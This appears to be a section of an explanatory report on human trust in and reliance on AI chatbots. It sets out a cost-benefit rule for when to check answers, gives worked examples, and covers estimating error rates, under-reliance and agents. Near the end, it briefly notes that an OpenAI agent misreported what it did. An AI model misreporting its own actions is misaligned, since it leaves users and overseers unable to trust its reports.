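Ryser and colleagues interpret the survey answers as calibrated trust, because people did not reject chatbots altogether and some adjusted their trust to the stakes. One participant would trust the information completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70% to 80% if it had to be correct. High stakes do not in themselves make a chatbot's answer less likely to be right, so this person was probably describing how much checking a task deserves. Checking more when the stakes are higher can be sensible, but the survey did not compare anyone's trust with a model's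 accuracy, so it cannot show that the trust was calibrated.

### When attitudes and actions differ

Questionnaires can make it hard to distinguish trust from reliance. *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-item trust scale, developed with 1,000 Americans, that has two parts named "closeness" and "reliance". The reliance part still measures what people report about themselves, so a high score does not show that they follow a model's answers.

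A November 2026 experiment found a change in behaviour without a change in trust. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment, each with three firm requirements. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one sound recommendation and two that each broke a requirement, such as a limit on the deposit.

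People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones, but did not report trusting the assistant more in general. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in the part of the recommendation that a question had covered. For example, an assistant might ask whether someone prefers to install a smart lock herself and respect her preference, but still miss her installation deadline. Asking the question makes the recommendation more personal but does not show that the assistant checked the deadline.

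Of these 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI. In a pilot study with 21 other people, only six noticed that a requirement had been broken, and one noticed a factual error that contradicted the sources provided.

Other experiments changed people's attitudes with little or no change in their behaviour. The companion video made people attribute more of a mind to language models but did not make them follow Theta's answers more often, and the warnings tested by Ibrahim and colleagues lowered trust in a flattering chatbot without reliably reducing its influence. On the population task, participants' trust in ChatGPT correlated fairly strongly with how often they took its advice (r = 0.58), but they rated their trust at the end of the experiment, when they could remember what they had done. These experiments suggest that people's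 beliefs about a model often affect their behaviour less than the earlier calculation about delegating a charitable gift assumed.

### Older models and current ones

Several of these results come from old models. The AUC figures for model confidence describe GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini. Theta's replies came from ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity in the summer of 2024, and the phrases in the trivia game came from models no newer than GPT-4 and Claude 2. The population task did not use a model.

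The findings about people may hold for longer than those about models. A reader who takes length as a sign of accuracy can make the same mistake with a 2026 model. In the two 2026 experiments with planted errors, people also accepted wrong answers, even when they could search the web or check the answer against a written list of requirements.

Current models could still change the result in either direction. Many now search the web and show sources, whereas none of the ChatGPT replies that Kim and colleagues collected in 2024 included any. Some also answer "I don't know" more often, as Gemini 4 Argon does on the factual test described earlier, which gives users a signal they lacked with older models. But a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, so users have fewer chances to learn what its mistakes look like.

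The errors planted in the 2026 experiments may not be ones that current models would make, and researchers set the error rates far above a good model's rate on ordinary questions. Repeating the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with a current model's own answers would show whether people can now tell which of its answers are right.

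## How much to rely on an assistant: a rule and its limits

People in these experiments could rarely tell which of a chatbot's answers were wrong, but a user can still decide sensibly which ones to check. The decision depends on how often the chatbot makes mistakes in that kind of task, how serious a mistake would be and how much effort a check takes.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an answer is wrong with probability p, a mistake would cost L, and a check that would catch it costs c. Using the answer unchecked loses p × L on average, so the check pays when

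p × L > c

Suppose the tax user's chatbot gets a certain kind of figure wrong 2% of the time. A wrong figure would cost her $500, and looking it up takes time that she values at $5. An unchecked figure costs her 0.02 × $500 = $10 on average, so she should check. But if the chatbot's frank and friendly manner leads her to think the error rate is 0.5%, she will expect to lose only $2.50 and skip the check, which leaves her $5 worse off per figure on average.

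The break-even error rate is c/L, or 1% in this example. Her good impression does harm because it moves her estimate from above 1% to below it. If a wrong figure would cost only $20, the break-even rate would be 25%, and she should skip the check with either estimate. If it would cost $5,000, the rate would be 0.1%, and she should check with either estimate.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people already weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, often without noticing. Users' own accounts fit this. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a relevant answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes. Some checked work they were about to send to a client, while others didn't check because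 they used AI only for fun. A few had stopped checking because the answers had seemed accurate. Some also wanted to know how often AI is wrong, which is the p in the rule.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) extends this reasoning to how long a check should take. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. In one example, κ is 5 minutes, repairing an error takes 10 minutes, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time on average when the error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, and the best checking time is 5 × ln(error rate/0.85%) minutes. The table applies these formulas to drafts of which 10% actually contain an error.

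| Error rate the user assumes | Time spent checking | Drafts with an undetected error | Average loss from the wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 4.2% | 12 minutes |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.8% | None |
| 50% | 20.4 minutes | 0.2% | 4 minutes |

Underestimating an assistant's error rate by a factor of five does three times as much harm as overestimating it by the same factor, so a user who is unsure should lean towards checking.

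Lijo also tested the effect of a false reputation, using an AI reviewer that could look up the nine figures in a financial brief. In 30% of the briefs, one figure was wrong. When Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% of the briefs had an error, it looked up about two figures per brief instead of all nine, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure instead of none. The reviewer had the costs of checking and of errors in its prompt, so the result doesn't show how people would behave.

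### Where character enters the rule

Under the rule, a trait such as honesty or kindness can affect the decision only if it predicts errors in the task at hand and so changes p. Warmth is a poor reason to rely on an assistant more, since the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warmer made more errors.

Candour could be useful if the chatbot attached its warnings to the answers that were wrong. Suppose two chatbots each give the tax user 1,000 figures, 20 of which are wrong, and each adds a warning to 15 of those 20.

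| | Selective chatbot | Indiscriminate chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct figures with a warning | 45 of 980 | 735 of 980 |
| Error rate among figures with a warning | 25% | 2% |
| Error rate among figures without one | 0.5% | 2% |

With the selective chatbot, she can check the 60 figures that carry a warning and skip the rest. The other chatbot's warnings don't help her decide which figures to check, though it may well seem humbler to her. She can find out which kind she has only by counting how often figures with and without warnings are wrong.

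### Estimating an error rate from one's own trials

To estimate p, a user needs questions that resemble the work she wants done and have known answers. The tax user could easily draw these from last year's return, if an accountant has already checked it.

Suppose she tries 30 figures and the chatbot gets them all right. With a true error rate of 10%, this would still happen 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). At 95% confidence, she can rule out only error rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 10%. When there are no mistakes, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. One mistake in 30 raises it to about 15%.

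She would need about 300 trials without a mistake to show in this way that the error rate is below her break-even rate of 1%. Even a chatbot with an error rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of making no mistakes in that many trials.

The upper limit is a cautious figure, and the rule needs a best estimate. A user who starts with no idea of the error rate can use

p = (errors + 1) / (trials + 2)

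After 30 correct answers, the formula gives an estimated error rate of 1/32, or about 3%, so the tax user should keep checking. She would need 98 correct answers in a row to bring the estimate down to 1%. The formula treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand, which is too pessimistic for most uses of a current model. Good published results on similar tasks would justify a lower starting estimate.

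The wording of a trial question also affects the result. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on reworded versions of school mathematics problems. The median model failed at least one rewording for 18% of the problems it had solved in their original form, and solved at least one rewording for 64% of those it had failed. Asking each question in several ways is therefore a better test than asking it once, but 30 versions of one question can't replace 30 different questions.

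### Making informal tests more systematic

Most users' tests are looser than this. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe-testing", in which people try a model on their own prompts and judge it from experience. Of 51 volunteers, nearly all with technical backgrounds, 82% had done it. They most often tried tasks from their own work and compared models' answers side by side. Correctness was named as a criterion by 92%, clarity by 59%, and how well the answer fitted their way of working by 41%.

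The researchers also examined 40 public comparisons of models, such as YouTube reviews and Reddit threads. They found that testers adapt both their questions and how they judge the answers. The researchers then automated both steps for programming problems. Given a short description of a user, a language model rewrites each problem as that user might put it. LLM judges then compare two models' answers from that user's point of view. A correct answer beats an incorrect one, and the judges decide the remaining cases on qualities such as clarity.

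The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model, for two invented users.

| Wording of the problems | Beginner | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 91% |
| Neutral rewording | 6% | 93% |
| Rewritten for the user | 77% | 58% |

The beginner's preferred model changed when the problems were rewritten to resemble a beginner's questions. However, human and LLM judges agreed too little on a small sample of the rewritten problems to confirm this result.

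These percentages measure preferences, not p. Two models can be equally accurate even if one explains its answers more pleasantly. A user who wants an error rate should write down what counts as a mistake before reading the answers, and record mistakes separately from her impressions. If she is comparing models, she could ask someone else to hide the models' names.

### Easy questions and consistent answers

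Published tests can help when a user has too few trials of her own. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It grouped the questions into families of four close variants and ran them repeatedly.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated runs and close variants. Given several attempts, the same models could solve every family of questions, so they were capable but inconsistent.

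For a single answer, the single-try result applies, and it implies a p of 2% to 4% on these questions. But a user who watches a model do a task once and then hands over all similar tasks is relying on its consistency. If the model gets each figure right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 74% chance of getting all ten figures right in a set of ten.

These rates do not carry over directly to everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. That makes it harder for models than a random set of easy questions. The results are more useful for showing what kinds of errors models make. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, though this share also depends on how many questions had pictures. Someone who photographs her receipts should probably assume a higher p than someone who types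 in the amounts.

### The cost of too little reliance

A user can lose more by avoiding a chatbot than by trusting it too much. Suppose the tax user could work out each figure herself, but it would take time worth $40 and she would get 6% of the figures wrong. Suppose also that a check catches every error.

| Option | Time | Average loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it out herself | $40 | $30 | $70 |
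| Use the chatbot without checking | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Use the chatbot and check | $5 | $0 | $5 |

Skipping the check costs her $5 more per figure than using the chatbot and checking, and doing without the chatbot costs her $65 more. Using it and checking would still be the cheapest option even if she distrusted it enough to put its error rate at 20%. When a check is quick and dependable, her opinion of the chatbot's character therefore makes almost no difference to which option she should choose.

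In experiments, people sometimes reject good advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes one in which an AI adviser was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw only its overall advice followed 68% of the correct advice and rejected 44% of the incorrect advice, so they responded appropriately in 62% of cases. Following the advice every time would have raised this to 75%. When participants overrode the advice, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

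In the question-answering contest in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from AI help and were misled in 1.7% of the cases where their own first answer was right. People followed wrong advice far more often in the experiments with Theta, but those questions were deliberately difficult. Yazan and colleagues note that under-reliance can be as harmful as over-reliance, though researchers have studied it less.

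Studies of professional work show that people can lose out by relying on an assistant too little or too much. Lijo cites an experiment in which people with AI help finished writing tasks in 40% less time and received 18% higher grades. In another, consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those who used GPT-4 after some training in prompting took 26 minutes instead of 38, but only 60% of them reached the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those who worked without GPT-4. By Lijo's calculation, the time saved was worth it only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

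Those experiments used older models. Current models outperform many users on many more tasks, so users lose more by avoiding them. Kelly and colleagues mention gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university teams, but leading models can still misread the colours of letters in a neon sign. A user who dismisses a model as useless after such a mistake may lose more than one who trusts it a little too much.

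### Advice with no checkable answer

The rule works badly for personal advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. If a chatbot advises a user to end a friendship, there may be no fact that would make the advice wrong, so p has no clear meaning. The paper also cites evidence that people accept advice from systems they have reservations about, so the user's doubts about the chatbot may not protect her.

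She can still check any factual claims the advice depends on, such as whether a landlord may keep a deposit. She can also test whether the chatbot is just agreeing with her by describing the dispute in a new chat as the other person would. If it now supports the other person, its earlier support was little evidence of who was right. If it gives the same verdict both times, it is at least not just agreeing with whoever is asking, though its advice could still be bad.

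### Errors the user cannot recognise

The rule so far assumes that the check catches every error. If it catches only a share s of them, it is worthwhile when s × p × L > c. If the tax user would recognise only 30% of wrong figures, her check would save 0.3 × 0.02 × $500 = $3 on average, which is less than its $5 cost. She should skip it, but she would still lose $10 per figure on average. An expert who would catch 95% of the errors would be worth paying up to $9.50 per figure.

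Her trials are also unreliable if she judges the answers by eye and misses many of the errors. If she notices only 30% of errors, 30 apparently perfect answers are compatible with a true error rate as high as about 32%, instead of 10%. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of respondents described checking when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. People who rely on this habit will miss errors that look plausible.

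*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task themselves, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and check the result. In the model, a small difference in workers' ability to detect errors can lead to a sharp difference in behaviour. Good checkers delegate and verify, so their work can improve. Poor checkers catch too few errors for verification to be worth the effort, so they may delegate without checking and produce worse work than before. This can happen even if they know exactly how accurate the AI is, because the employer bears some of the consequences of their mistakes.

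### Agents that act before anyone checks

An agent can send a payment or delete a file before its user has anything to check. The user may find a mistake afterwards but won't always be able to undo it. She therefore has to apply the rule before each important action, with L as the damage that action could do. For example, she might let an agent read her files freely but require it to ask before it deletes or sends anything.

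Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 0.5% of its steps, and the steps are independent, it has a 22% chance of at least one such mistake in 50 steps. When checking every step would take too long, the user can reduce L instead, for example by keeping backups or setting a spending limit. The agent's own report is a weak check, because an agent can misreport what it did, as one of OpenAI's did.

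### When an update makes experience stale

An estimate of p applies only to the version that produced the answers, so after an unnoticed update, even years of good experience can be a poor guide. A user who saves her test questions can run them again after an update, or every few months in case she missed one.

A small set of questions will reveal only large changes. If the error rate rises from 2% to 10%, a rerun of 30 questions has a 96% chance of producing at least one mistake. If it rises only to 4%, the chance is 71%, compared with 45% if nothing has changed. One mistake in the rerun is therefore a reason to try more questions before deciding the chatbot has got worse. Until then, she should go back to checking the answers where a mistake would be serious.
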